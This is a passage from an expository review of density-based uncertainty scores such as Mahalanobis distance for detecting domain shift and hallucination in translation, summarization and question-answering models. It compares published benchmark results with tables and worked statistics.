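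Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same German–English data with two annotators. They found hallucination rates of 1–2% on medical text and 33–35% in other domains, so the result does not depend on one person's judgment.

Müller and colleagues' explanation fits the case for density scores well. A neural translator is in effect a language model of English that also receives a German sentence, and no explicit mechanism forces it to cover the whole sentence. If the sentence's representation lies outside the training distribution, the model may ignore it and write a likely medical sentence instead. However, they did not measure distances, and these outputs are unfaithful to the source rather than false, since the sentence about renal impairment could be true of some drug.

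The amount of shift also doesn't determine the hallucination rate. Müller and colleagues trained an older type of translator, a phrase-based statistical system, on the same medical text. Its average score on the other domains was almost identical, at 11.8 against 11.7 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. But only 4% of its translations were hallucinations, because it tended to fail by writing broken English.

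Even a search setting can change the hallucination rate. Translation models often use beam search, which keeps the $k$ most probable partial translations at each step. When Wang and Sennrich raised $k$ from 1 to 50, one model's rate on unfamiliar domains rose from 27% to 39%. The inputs' density scores would be the same at both settings.

They trace part of the problem to training. A translation model normally learns to predict each word from the correct previous words, but in use it has to continue from the words it has already produced. On unfamiliar text, their model gave correct translations and random medical sentences similar probabilities after the first few words. Once a translation has started badly, the model's probabilities therefore do little to favor words that match the source. A training method that scores whole translations reduced the hallucination rate from 33% to 26% at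 a beam size of 4.

Simple measures of novelty do not rank the domains correctly either. About 20% of the words in the software texts were absent from the medical training data, compared with 19% in the Koran and 18% in the subtitles. Yet the neural translator scored 17.1 BLEU on the software texts, 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on the subtitles.

### Detecting the new domain

Ren and colleagues tested density scores directly. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They then gave it articles from other news publishers, which they call near domains, and Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat dialogues, which they call far domains. Their measure of word overlap with XSum supports this division. A held-out part of XSum scores 7.3, the two near-domain collections score 6.2 and 5.3, and the three far-domain collections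 score between 1.2 and 2.8.

The AUROC columns below show how well each score separates the new domain from XSum. Perplexity, the main alternative score, is high when a model assigns low probability to its own output. The last two columns give summary quality where Ren and colleagues report it.

| Texts | Input MD | Input RMD | Output RMD | Perplexity | Human rating | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
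| XSum | – | – | – | – | 0.698 | 0.474 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.424 | 0.624 | 0.226 |
| Newsroom | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.450 | 0.140 |
| Forum discussions | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.800 | – | – |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.851 | 0.376 | 0.210 |

All the density scores detect the far domains almost perfectly. Subtracting the background distance helps most with the near domains, where plain MD is weaker. Perplexity is worse throughout, and its AUROC falls below 0.5 on CNN/Daily Mail because the model's summaries of those articles tend to have slightly lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles.

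For translation, Ren and colleagues used a model trained on English–French data from WMT, a yearly translation workshop. They measured quality with BLEURT, a trained model that compares a translation with a human one and usually scores it between 0 and 1. Translations of held-out text from the training domain scored 0.674.

| Texts | AUROC of input RMD | AUROC of perplexity | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
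| Law | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.570 | 0.731 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.363 | 0.643 |
| Software | 0.959 | 0.343 | 0.588 |
| Noisy online comments | 0.943 | 0.633 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.359 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.657 | 0.491 |

The law texts are good evidence for distance as a measure of quality, even though they look like a failure of detection. They come from a different collection, but they share almost as many words and phrases with the training data as the held-out text does, and the translator performed best on them. The density score therefore correctly rated them as familiar, although they were labeled as a new domain.

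The score can also respond to features that have little to do with difficulty. Ren and colleagues deleted sentences from an article one at a time to see which ones raised its score. In their example, the sentences that raised it were tweets with emojis that the web scraper had left in.

### How far quality falls

Crowdworkers rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. Each summary had three raters, and Ren and colleagues divided the median rating by 5. The average score fell from 0.698 on XSum to 0.376 on chat dialogues, so the model did much worse on distant texts.

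Output RMD separates CNN/Daily Mail articles from XSum articles with an AUROC of 0.958, but readers rated the CNN/Daily Mail summaries only about a tenth lower on average. Withholding every summary that the detector flagged would lose many that readers considered nearly as good as the familiar XSum ones.

The results look different when measured automatically with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. The score falls by more than half between XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, partly because a CNN/Daily Mail reference has several sentences, while the model learned to write one. ROUGE-1 also ranks the chat summaries above the Reddit summaries, but human raters preferred the Reddit ones.

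Neither measure tests whether a summary is true. Crowdworkers were told to consider how informative and fluent a summary was and whether it was faithful to the article. One of the worst summaries, for a story about a man who fled from police into a creek, read "All images are copyrighted." That is useless as a summary, but it may well be true. Such an obvious failure to do the task is easier for a score to detect than a wrong birthplace in a fluent sentence.

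### Combining distance with perplexity

Perplexity predicts quality best on familiar texts. Ren and colleagues measure this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of output pairs that a score ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A perfect ranking has a $\tau$ of 1, and a random one has a $\tau$ of about 0. The $\tau$ between perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 on XSum but only 0.068 on chat dialogues.

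Ren and colleagues therefore combined the two scores. Distance should reflect a lack of relevant training data, while perplexity should reflect ambiguity in the text itself. Because the scores have different scales, they replaced each one with its percentile rank and added the ranks:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}} = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}} + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{distance}} .$$

A summary with higher perplexity than 70% of the others and a larger distance than 90% of them would score 160. For summaries, the table uses output RMD and gives $\tau$ with human ratings. For translations, it uses input RMD and gives $\tau$ with BLEURT.

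| Score | Summaries, XSum only | Summaries, all datasets | Translations, training domain only | Translations, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 or less | 0.361 |

On translations from the training domain, the sum reached 0.321, barely above perplexity alone, and on XSum summaries it did slightly worse than perplexity. Nearly all of the benefit appears when familiar and unfamiliar texts are mixed. On the mixed translations, the sum also did better than COMET, a separate neural network trained on human judgments, which reached 0.336.

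Ren and colleagues tested selective generation by plotting the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. With quality rated by humans, the area under this curve was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output RMD and 0.478 for the sum of ranks. For translations, distance beat perplexity only when they withheld more than about 65% of the outputs, but the sum of ranks beat both at almost every rate.

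Filtering by the sum removed summaries of chat dialogues and Reddit stories first, and removed hardly any from the two news datasets until about 30% of all summaries had been withheld. Much of the gain could therefore come from distinguishing the datasets. Discarding every summary of a chat dialogue or Reddit story would raise the average rating from 0.54 to 0.66 without assessing any individual summary.

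### Pooled and within-domain correlations

Across several domains combined, a score can correlate with quality even if it doesn't separate good outputs from bad ones within any single domain, as long as it is higher in the domains where the model does worse. Ren and colleagues report $\tau$ separately for each summarization dataset, which shows how much of the overall correlation arises this way. A positive $\tau$ means that higher scores go with lower human ratings.

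| Score | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |

The correlation for input RMD almost disappears within three of the four datasets. With 100 summaries per dataset, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.07, positive or negative, so only the correlation for chat dialogues is large enough to suggest a real relation.

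The overall correlation is still 0.336 because most pairs of summaries come from different datasets. Four groups of 100 summaries form 79,800 pairs, and only about a quarter of them (19,800) lie within one dataset. The average $\tau$ within datasets is 0.033, so these pairs contribute only about 0.01 to the total, ignoring ties. Randomly shuffling the input scores within each dataset would lower the overall correlation only from 0.336 to about 0.33.

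Output RMD does better. Its correlation is weak on XSum but clear on the other three datasets, and it is strongest on chat dialogues. One plausible reason is that badly broken summaries, like the one about copyrighted images, have unusual hidden states, which only a score of the output can detect.

For translations, input RMD has a $\tau$ of 0.197 within the law texts, about the same as its overall value, but $\tau$ is negative within the Koran and software texts, at −0.071 and −0.060. Perplexity has a $\tau$ of at least 0.222 within each of the ten translation datasets. Perplexity would therefore be more useful than input RMD for a translation service that handles a single kind of document.

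### Distance scores against ensembles

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, compared distance scores with ensembles on translation, summarization and question answering. For translation and summarization, an ensemble was several copies of a model trained from different random starting points, and disagreement among the copies was treated as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar inputs were texts from another dataset, texts in another language, and familiar texts with the words shuffled.

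Distance performed best on summarization. Across 16 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar texts, the AUROC of MD on the input ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. Ensemble and likelihood scores were inconsistent, and sometimes ranked familiar texts as less familiar than the unfamiliar ones. When the familiar texts were film reviews and the unfamiliar ones were BBC articles, one ensemble score had an AUROC of 0.10, while MD separated the two perfectly. The robust version of the distance was less reliable than plain MD. With BBC articles as the familiar texts, its input score had an AUROC of only 0.58 on film reviews, compared with 0.87 for MD.

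The translation results depended on the model. An English–German translator that received French sentences often copied them unchanged and assigned the copies a high probability. Its likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.33, while input MD reached 0.92. For an English–Russian translator, MD reached only 0.74 on French, while the likelihood score and the best ensemble both reached 0.88. On Reddit comments, MD reached 0.72 and the best ensemble reached 0.81. These gaps are fairly large, although Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the density methods as slightly worse.

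Measuring distance took much less computing time than running the ensemble. In one translation experiment, the ensemble took 9,533 seconds, while a single model translated the texts in 834 seconds and the density calculation added about 152.

The drop in summary quality again depends partly on the measure. A summarizer trained on BBC articles scored 0.197 on other BBC articles using ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary. It scored 0.052 on BBC articles with scrambled words and 0.020 on ordinary emails, although emails are surely easier to understand than scrambled articles. The reference summaries for the emails are subject lines of about seven tokens, while the model had learned to write full sentences.

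Question answering is the task closest to factual hallucination. Vazhentsev and colleagues used T5, a model already trained to answer questions from memory, without training it further on their question sets. Input MD, with English questions from the RuBQ set as the reference, had an AUROC of 1.00 on Russian versions of the questions, 0.95 on scrambled ones and 0.87 on Mintaka, another set of English questions.

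They also measured accuracy, using a larger version of T5. It answered 17.0% of the RuBQ questions correctly, 11.6% of the Mintaka questions, 5.3% of the scrambled questions and none of the Russian ones. In an equal mix of RuBQ and Mintaka questions, the error rates would be 83.0% and 88.4%, and a detector that perfectly separated the two sets would predict errors with an AUROC of only

$$\frac12 + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.884-0.830)}{2 \times 0.857 \times 0.143} \approx 0.56 .$$

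A score that separates two sets of ordinary trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.87, but carries no other information about errors, would reach about 0.54 when used to predict them. For an equal mix of English and Russian questions, a perfect detector of Russian would reach 0.77, because the model cannot answer in Russian. Density scores therefore look useful for catching inputs that a model cannot process, but not for choosing between sets of ordinary trivia questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues evaluated only the detection of unfamiliar inputs and left selecting reliable answers to future work.

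### News from after the training data

A domain can also change with little effect on the form of a text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, tested summarizers on BBC and CNN articles published between 2020 and 2022, after the models' training data ended. They looked for articles about people whose political offices had changed. In one example, PEGASUS wrote "Vice President Joe Biden" in its summaries of both a 2015 article, where the title was correct, and a 2021 article that called him president.

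Cheang and colleagues had four of the paper's authors check summaries of 150 articles from each test set, with two people on each summary. They classed a hallucination as outdated if it had been true before the article appeared. On the later BBC articles, they put outdated hallucinations at 39.8% for PEGASUS and 33.3% for a model without pre-training. PEGASUS still hallucinated less overall. Pre-training made its summaries more faithful but also led it to insert outdated facts.

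The figures were only 3.9% and 4.7% on the later CNN articles, although those articles came from the same years. Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the summaries used in fine-tuning. BBC summaries often depart from the article's wording, which teaches a model to rely on what it remembers, while CNN summaries mostly copy the article. The passage of time made these errors possible, but the style of the training data strongly affected how often they occurred.

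The articles were chosen because they contradict old knowledge, so these rates would probably be lower for later news in general. Cheang and colleagues did not compute density scores, but a density score may well miss these errors because articles about President Biden and Vice President Biden are much alike in topic and style. The errors are both unfaithful to the article and false about the world.

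### From narrow models to chat models

Ren and colleagues tested a summarizer fine-tuned on one publisher's articles, so a chat transcript was clearly unfamiliar input. A chat model has no such clear boundary, because it was trained on news, laws, subtitles and conversations, and its users expect it to handle all of them.

Ren and colleagues expected their method to work with large general models such as GPT-3, but they tested only encoder–decoder models, which process the whole input before generating output. Agnimo and colleagues apply density scores to chat models, using labels for hallucination rather than domain.

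In a control experiment, Müller and colleagues trained another translation model on all five of their domains. Average BLEU on the four non-medical domains rose from 11.7 to 35.4, and law reached 62.3, slightly above the 61.4 for medical text. A density score fitted only to medical sentences would probably still mark legal sentences as unfamiliar, although this model translated both about equally well. BLEU on the Koran also rose, but only to 15.9, so some texts remain hard to translate, or hard to score with BLEU, even after a model has trained on them.

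## Benchmarks that compare density scores with labelled hallucinations

Agnimo and colleagues checked 46 scores, including MD, RMD and RDE, against labels for whether each answer was hallucinated, whereas the domain-shift experiments labelled each text by its source. The benchmark's test items came from the same datasets as its reference items, so there was no domain shift. The density scores did badly, and none had an AUROC above 0.51 on any of four tasks when averaged over three models.

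### Four tasks and their labels

The three chat models are Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which date from 2023. For each task, Agnimo and colleagues used about 1,000 examples to fit the scores that need a reference set and about 2,000 to test them. The last column gives the lowest and highest error rates among the models.

| Dataset | Task | What counts as an error | Source of labels | Errors |
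|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summarize a document, answer a question from a passage, or describe structured data | Any part of the answer lacks support in the source or contradicts it | Human annotators | 57–67% |
| PreciseWikiQA | Answer a short factual question from memory | The answer is incorrect | A language model | 86–93% |
| LongWiki | Write a long encyclopedic answer from memory | The quality score is below 0.5 | A language model | 74–89% |
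| NonExistentRefusal | Respond to a question about an invented thing | The answer accepts that the thing exists | A language model | 83–96% |

RAGTruth's human labels apply only to particular answers written by six models, so Agnimo and colleagues had to choose from those six. They used the three small ones with public weights and ran each model's labelled answers back through it to recover the probabilities, because newly generated answers would have had no labels.

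For the other tasks, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers. Replacing it with a Qwen model of similar size, as a check, hardly changed the ranking of the 45 or so scores, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.995. The two judges agreed less about individual answers, and gave the same label to only 72% of Mistral's long answers. The comparison between scores therefore seems more reliable than any single label, although both judges could make the same mistake and nobody had validated the Qwen judge against people.

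Agnimo and colleagues excluded PreciseWikiQA answers in which the model declined to respond, so those results concern errors among attempted answers. On LongWiki, the quality score also rewards a large number of supported claims, so an answer can be labelled an error for having too few. Llama-2-13B averaged only 19 claims per answer against a quota of 32, and 1,729 of its 1,999 answers counted as errors, compared with 1,262 if the labels had depended on precision alone.

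### How the density scores did

The table gives the mean AUROC over the three models, with the lowest and highest in parentheses. Sequence likelihood here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its answer, so a less likely answer gets a higher score. The last row uses only the number of tokens in the answer.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
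|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.27 (0.23–0.33) | 0.50 (0.47–0.52) | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.35 (0.18–0.60) |
| RMD | 0.29 (0.25–0.33) | 0.48 (0.45–0.50) | 0.42 (0.36–0.49) | 0.30 (0.18–0.52) |
| RDE | 0.32 (0.25–0.39) | 0.51 (0.38–0.59) | 0.49 (0.44–0.58) | 0.36 (0.25–0.52) |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.64 (0.53–0.76) | 0.71 (0.64–0.76) | 0.56 (0.52–0.59) | 0.67 (0.57–0.76) |
| Perplexity | 0.44 (0.35–0.56) | 0.64 (0.55–0.71) | 0.57 (0.53–0.59) | 0.43 (0.25–0.55) |
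| Token count | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) | 0.61 (0.59–0.64) | 0.49 (0.48–0.50) | 0.70 (0.57–0.87) |

The four tasks and three models form 12 combinations. MD and RMD were among the five worst scores in ten of them, and RDE in seven. The top of the ranking was much less stable. For the same model, the rankings of all the scores barely agreed between tasks, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.09 to 0.13.

PreciseWikiQA is the closest of the four to the question about Edith Hallam's birthplace, and MD did no better than chance on it. MD scored 0.52, 0.50 and 0.47 on the three models, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so a slight relation in either direction is possible but a useful one is very unlikely. The errors were still predictable, since two measures of disagreement among repeated answers reached 0.75. A program that compared each answer with the correct one reached 0.90.

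On RAGTruth, MD was much worse than chance for every model. Hallucinated answers tended to lie closer to the reference set than supported ones, the opposite of what users of the score expect. Its PRR was −0.48, so withholding the most distant answers would have considerably lowered the average quality of the rest. Reversing the score would give a mean AUROC of 0.73, higher than that of any of the 46 scores in their original direction.

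Elsewhere, the direction of the relationship varies by model. On NonExistentRefusal, MD had an AUROC of 0.18 with Llama-2-7B and 0.60 with Llama-2-13B. On PreciseWikiQA, RDE had an AUROC of 0.38 with Mistral but 0.57 and 0.59 with the two Llama models. Reversing the score because it helps with one model could therefore worsen detection with another.

### Typical answers and long answers

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density scores fail because the model generates a hallucinated answer in the same way as a correct one, so neither "Norwich" nor "Derby" requires an unusual hidden state. They add that the results may depend on the reference data, the background corpus, the layer and how the vectors are shortened.

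This explanation fits the PreciseWikiQA results well, because the AUROC should be about 0.5 if true and false answers are equally typical. It doesn't explain an AUROC of 0.27, which requires hallucinated answers to be more typical than supported ones.

Hallucinations are also hard to detect because they usually make up a small part of an answer. Annotators marked hallucinations in 1,207 of Llama-2-7B's 1,959 answers on RAGTruth, but the marked parts made up at least a quarter of the tokens in only 134 of those. Answers in this dataset average about 194 tokens. The density score averages the hidden states of all these tokens, so one unsupported clause can hardly change it. Again, this would push the AUROC toward 0.5 rather than below it.

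Answer length is one possible explanation for the reversal. Agnimo and colleagues divided RAGTruth answers into five groups by length. For Llama-2-13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. This is unsurprising, because longer answers have more clauses and a single unsupported clause makes the whole answer count as an error. Within the groups, token count predicted errors poorly, with mean AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

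Other scores depended on length in different ways. Sequence likelihood stayed informative in all five groups for Mistral but fell to about chance or below for both Llama models. A score based on attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each token, improved from 0.50 in the shortest group to 0.77 in the longest for Llama-2-13B but showed no such trend for Mistral. Length therefore explains part of the overall results for only some scores.

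If long answers also tend to have smaller distances, length could produce the reversal of MD on RAGTruth. But length can't fully explain the reversal across tasks. On LongWiki, 99.45% of Llama-2-13B's answers stopped at the 256-token limit, so they had nearly the same length, and MD still had an AUROC of only 0.35.

### Familiar compared with what?

The density scores in this benchmark come from the answer's hidden states rather than the prompt's, so they do not directly measure input novelty. An answer can be distant because the question was unusual, the answer was unusual, or both. The results are therefore evidence against using density scores to check finished answers, but only indirect evidence about scores computed from the prompt.

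The reference sets probably also contain many errors. The hybrid score that Agnimo and colleagues test compares each new answer with the model's own answers to the fitting prompts, and NonExistentRefusal has no human-written answers to use instead. The density scores were therefore probably fitted to the model's own answers too. If errors were as common in the fitting examples as in the test examples, about 960 of Llama-2-7B's 1,000 reference answers described an invented thing as if it were real.

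An honest refusal is unusual compared with the answers in such a reference set. That would explain why MD gave refusals higher scores than errors with Llama-2-7B (which refused in 3.6% of cases) and Mistral (6.3%). The ordering changed with Llama-2-13B, which refused in 17% of cases. Refusals were still a minority there, so rarity alone doesn't explain the change. Refusals may be so alike that 170 examples are enough to make them look familiar, but three models are too few to establish this.

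A reference set of verified answers might work differently, since it would at least define familiarity by similarity to correct answers. But on a task where the model gets 90% of the questions wrong, collecting 1,000 correct answers would require about 10,000 questions and someone to check the model's answers.

### A thousand points in 4,096 dimensions

The hidden states of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have 4,096 entries, and those of Llama-2-13B have 5,120. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ points has rank at most $n-1$, so with 1,000 reference answers its rank is at most 999. That leaves at least 3,097 independent directions with zero estimated variance for the two 7B models and 4,121 for Llama-2-13B, so the matrix has no inverse.

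Researchers get around this by adding a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* lists 15 candidate values for it, from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-1}$. Agnimo and colleagues used this library without changing its scores, although their version may differ in detail. The constant unexpectedly affects what counts as distant.

Consider first the reference points themselves. The three corners of any triangle, however lopsided, all have the same squared MD from their mean, namely 4/3. The covariance matrix has enough freedom to stretch the plane until the triangle is equilateral. The same thing happens whenever $n$ points span $n-1$ dimensions. If the rows of $X$ are the reference vectors minus their mean, the squared distances lie on the diagonal of

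$$(n-1)\,X(X^{\top}X)^{+}X^{\top} = (n-1)\left(I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right),$$

where $^{+}$ marks an inverse restricted to the directions in which the points vary, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Every diagonal entry equals $(n-1)^2/n$, which is about 998 for 1,000 points. No reference answer is more typical than any other, and a very small $\lambda$ hardly changes this.

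A new answer will almost always differ from the mean in some directions in which the reference answers do not vary. A gap of $g$ in such a direction adds $g^2/\lambda$ to the squared distance. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-5}$, a gap of 0.1 adds 1,000, which is more than the total for any reference answer. A larger gap in a direction in which the reference answers do vary may add much less.

With a small constant, MD mostly measures how far an answer lies outside the space that the 1,000 reference answers happen to span. This may still be related to novelty, but it isn't the distance that the Gaussian account describes. A large constant would weaken this effect by making the score more like an ordinary Euclidean distance.

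More reference answers would help. Ren and colleagues used at least ten times as many examples, and their density scores detected new domains very well. But a lack of data probably isn't the only reason for the poor results on hallucinations. RDE first reduces the vectors to fewer coordinates, which is meant to avoid this problem, but its mean AUROC was still at or below 0.51 on all four tasks.

### A hybrid that behaves like perplexity

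The benchmark also contains two hybrid scores, which combine perplexity with MD or RMD by percentile rank, much as Ren and colleagues did. The version with MD is

$$\mathrm{HUQ}(x) = \tfrac12\left[F_{\mathrm{PPL}}(x)+F_{\mathrm{MD}}(x)\right],$$

where $F_{\mathrm{PPL}}$ is the share of reference answers whose perplexity is no higher than that of the new answer, and $F_{\mathrm{MD}}$ is the same for distance.

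The hybrid's mean AUROC equals that of perplexity to two decimal places on each of the four tasks. The per-model results are just as close on the two tasks where perplexity and MD differ most. This is surprising because the hybrid gives perplexity and MD equal weight, so it should usually differ from perplexity when MD ranks the answers very differently.

| Model | Task | MD | Perplexity | Hybrid |
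|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | NonExistentRefusal | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | NonExistentRefusal | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-13B | NonExistentRefusal | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, which is the most informative, MD ranked errors above refusals more often than not, while perplexity usually ranked them in the wrong order. Adding MD made no visible difference, though it should have helped.

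The likely reason is that every test answer was further from the mean than every reference answer, though this is an inference and Agnimo and colleagues do not report it. $F_{\mathrm{MD}}$ would then equal 1 for every test answer, and the hybrid would be $\tfrac12 F_{\mathrm{PPL}}+\tfrac12$, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. The covariance problem would produce this pattern if the constant was small.

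Small differences would remain because $F_{\mathrm{PPL}}$ can take only about 1,000 values, so some answers with different perplexities get the same hybrid score. On PreciseWikiQA, for example, Mistral's PRR was 0.35 for perplexity and 0.32 for the hybrid. A programming error that made the distance term constant could also explain the results. Checking the distances of the reference and test answers would show which explanation is right.

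Either way, these hybrids provide little evidence about whether distance improves predictions based on perplexity. Ren and colleagues found that it did when they mixed familiar and unfamiliar domains, and the apparent failure here doesn't contradict that finding.

### Likelihood scores by task

Fadeeva and colleagues ran an earlier comparison on two 7-billion-parameter models when they introduced *LM-Polygraph*. They covered question answering, summarization and translation, and measured quality by similarity to a reference text rather than by hallucination labels. Scores based on output probabilities usually worked best for both models. Fadeeva and colleagues considered density scores good at finding out-of-distribution inputs but possibly ill-suited to selective generation, because an input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar.

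The results for likelihood scores varied widely by task. For one model, with quality measured by word overlap, sequence likelihood had a PRR of 0.35 on the conversational questions in CoQA and 0.66 on the simple reasoning questions in bAbI. On summarization, its PRR was 0.24 for emails but only 0.01 for the BBC articles in XSum. Perplexity had a higher PRR than sequence likelihood on translation (0.41 against 0.32 for German and 0.32 against 0.25 for French) but a much lower one on CoQA (0.11).

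In both benchmarks, likelihood is a reasonable first choice for short answers, and success on one task doesn't carry over to another. Their results differ for some scores that measure disagreement among repeated answers. One such score uses whether the answers imply one another and ignores their probabilities. On CoQA, its PRR was only 0.20, compared with 0.35 for sequence likelihood. In the results of Agnimo and colleagues, the same score did slightly better than sequence likelihood on PreciseWikiQA, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.71. Semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and also uses their probabilities, was slightly below sequence likelihood in both cases, with a PRR of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.68.

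Some of this disagreement may come from how the benchmarks define a good answer. Word overlap penalizes a correct answer in unexpected words, while the judge for PreciseWikiQA can accept it. The tasks also differ, since CoQA questions come with a passage that contains the answer, whereas PreciseWikiQA tests memory. RAGTruth mixes summaries with answers drawn from passages, so its average doesn't measure summarization alone.

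### What natural prompts leave mixed together

All these results are observational. The experimenters used prompts without altering them, recorded the scores and the errors, and measured how closely the two were associated. This is the right test for someone who wants to use a score on similar prompts with a similar model. If MD has an AUROC of 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA, a service that answers such questions with Llama-2-7B shouldn't use MD to decide which answers to withhold, whatever the reason for the result.

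The reason matters to anyone who uses different prompts. A question about Hallam may have a high error rate because few documents mention her, because the question is ambiguous, or because its wording is hard for the model to process. Agnimo and colleagues did not vary these properties separately, so we cannot tell from their results which of them affect a density score or which caused the errors.

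Even an AUROC of exactly 0.5 doesn't mean that unfamiliar wording is harmless. Suppose that a model gets 50% of frequent facts and 90% of rare facts wrong when the wording is familiar, and that unusual wording raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that half of the familiar prompts ask for rare facts but only a quarter of the unusual ones do. The error rates are then

$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9=0.70$$

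for familiar prompts and

$$0.75\times0.6+0.25\times1.0=0.70$$

for unusual ones. A perfect detector of unusual wording would have an AUROC of 0.5, although unusual wording makes every kind of question harder.

PreciseWikiQA's questions also probably vary less in form than those of real users, because a language model wrote them all from Wikipedia pages. The null result is good evidence that distance doesn't separate known from unknown facts among questions of this kind, but weak evidence about slang, typing errors or strange instructions, which the dataset hardly contains.

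The age of the models also limits the results. Llama-2-7B correctly answered only about 7% of the PreciseWikiQA questions it attempted, so its results there rest on few correct answers. A current model would know more of the facts, and its remaining errors might be of a different kind. Agnimo and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the models and tasks they tested and call for tests on larger and more recent models.

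## Why results differ between question answering and summarization

Density scores did well in the summarization experiments and badly on short factual questions, but this difference may come from domain shift rather than the task. The summarization experiments moved a model to a new domain, while Agnimo and colleagues took their test and reference examples from the same datasets. Without a shift, results for the two tasks were more alike. Input RMD had almost no correlation with readers' ratings among BBC articles alone, and MD was at chance on PreciseWikiQA. With a shift, density scores could also detect unfamiliar questions, separating two sets of English trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.87.

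Two narrower puzzles remain. First, a shift that the score detects usually brings many more errors in summarization but only a few more in question answering. Second, on RAGTruth, which includes summaries, the score ranked answers in the wrong order. Five explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

### Where the answer comes from

To summarize a document, a model has to find the main points and restate them. It uses the same skill on every document, so if it processes one kind of document poorly, most of its summaries of that kind will be worse. This happened when the summarizer trained on BBC articles was given chat transcripts.

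To answer a closed-book question, a model must recall one fact from memory. Edith Hallam's birthplace and Albert Einstein's belong to the same domain, but a model may have learned only one of them, and the domain doesn't show which. A new set of questions may therefore contain about as many unknown facts as the old one. For example, T5's error rate rose by only about five percentage points from one set of English trivia questions to the other.

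The difference between the tasks is one of degree, because closed-book question answering also requires a model to understand its input, and summarization also relies partly on memory. T5 answered none of the Russian questions correctly, which fits the explanation, since a shift should cause errors in closed-book answering when it prevents the model from understanding the question. PEGASUS, a summarizer, relied on memory when it called a president "Vice President Joe Biden".

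Reading comprehension lies between question answering and summarization. The model answers a question from a supplied passage, so it needs to understand the passage but not remember the fact. If the results depend on where the answer comes from, density scores should predict errors when the passages come from a domain that the model reads badly.

In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure, the distance between the hidden states of a response's tokens and those of its own prompt, including the passage. They treated a large distance as a sign of hallucination. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.93 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On RAGTruth, it was 0.69 for passage questions and 0.60 for news summaries.

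The SQuAD result suggests that wrong answers can be recognizably far from the passage that should support them. But the distance is to one passage rather than to a reference set, and Oblovatny and colleagues used labeled examples to choose which parts of the model to measure. The SQuAD questions also differ from the RAGTruth questions more than the RAGTruth questions differ from the summaries. SQuAD has shorter passages and responses, and its labels come from GPT-4o rather than from people. Either difference could affect the results more than the task does.

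RAGTruth is the best evidence that the source of the answer can't be the whole explanation. Every prompt in it supplies the material for the answer, yet MD had a mean AUROC of 0.27. The score probably works only when there is also a shift large enough to impair the model's reading, and RAGTruth's test examples had no such shift. However, the lack of a shift would explain an AUROC near 0.5, not one as low as 0.27.

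### What the embedding varies with

Documents differ in topic, style, length and layout, so a new kind of document can change an embedding in many ways at once. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate embeddings of BBC articles from embeddings of general web text. It distinguished CNN/Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.651 for MD. The embeddings therefore contained almost all the information needed to tell which of the two collections an article came from.

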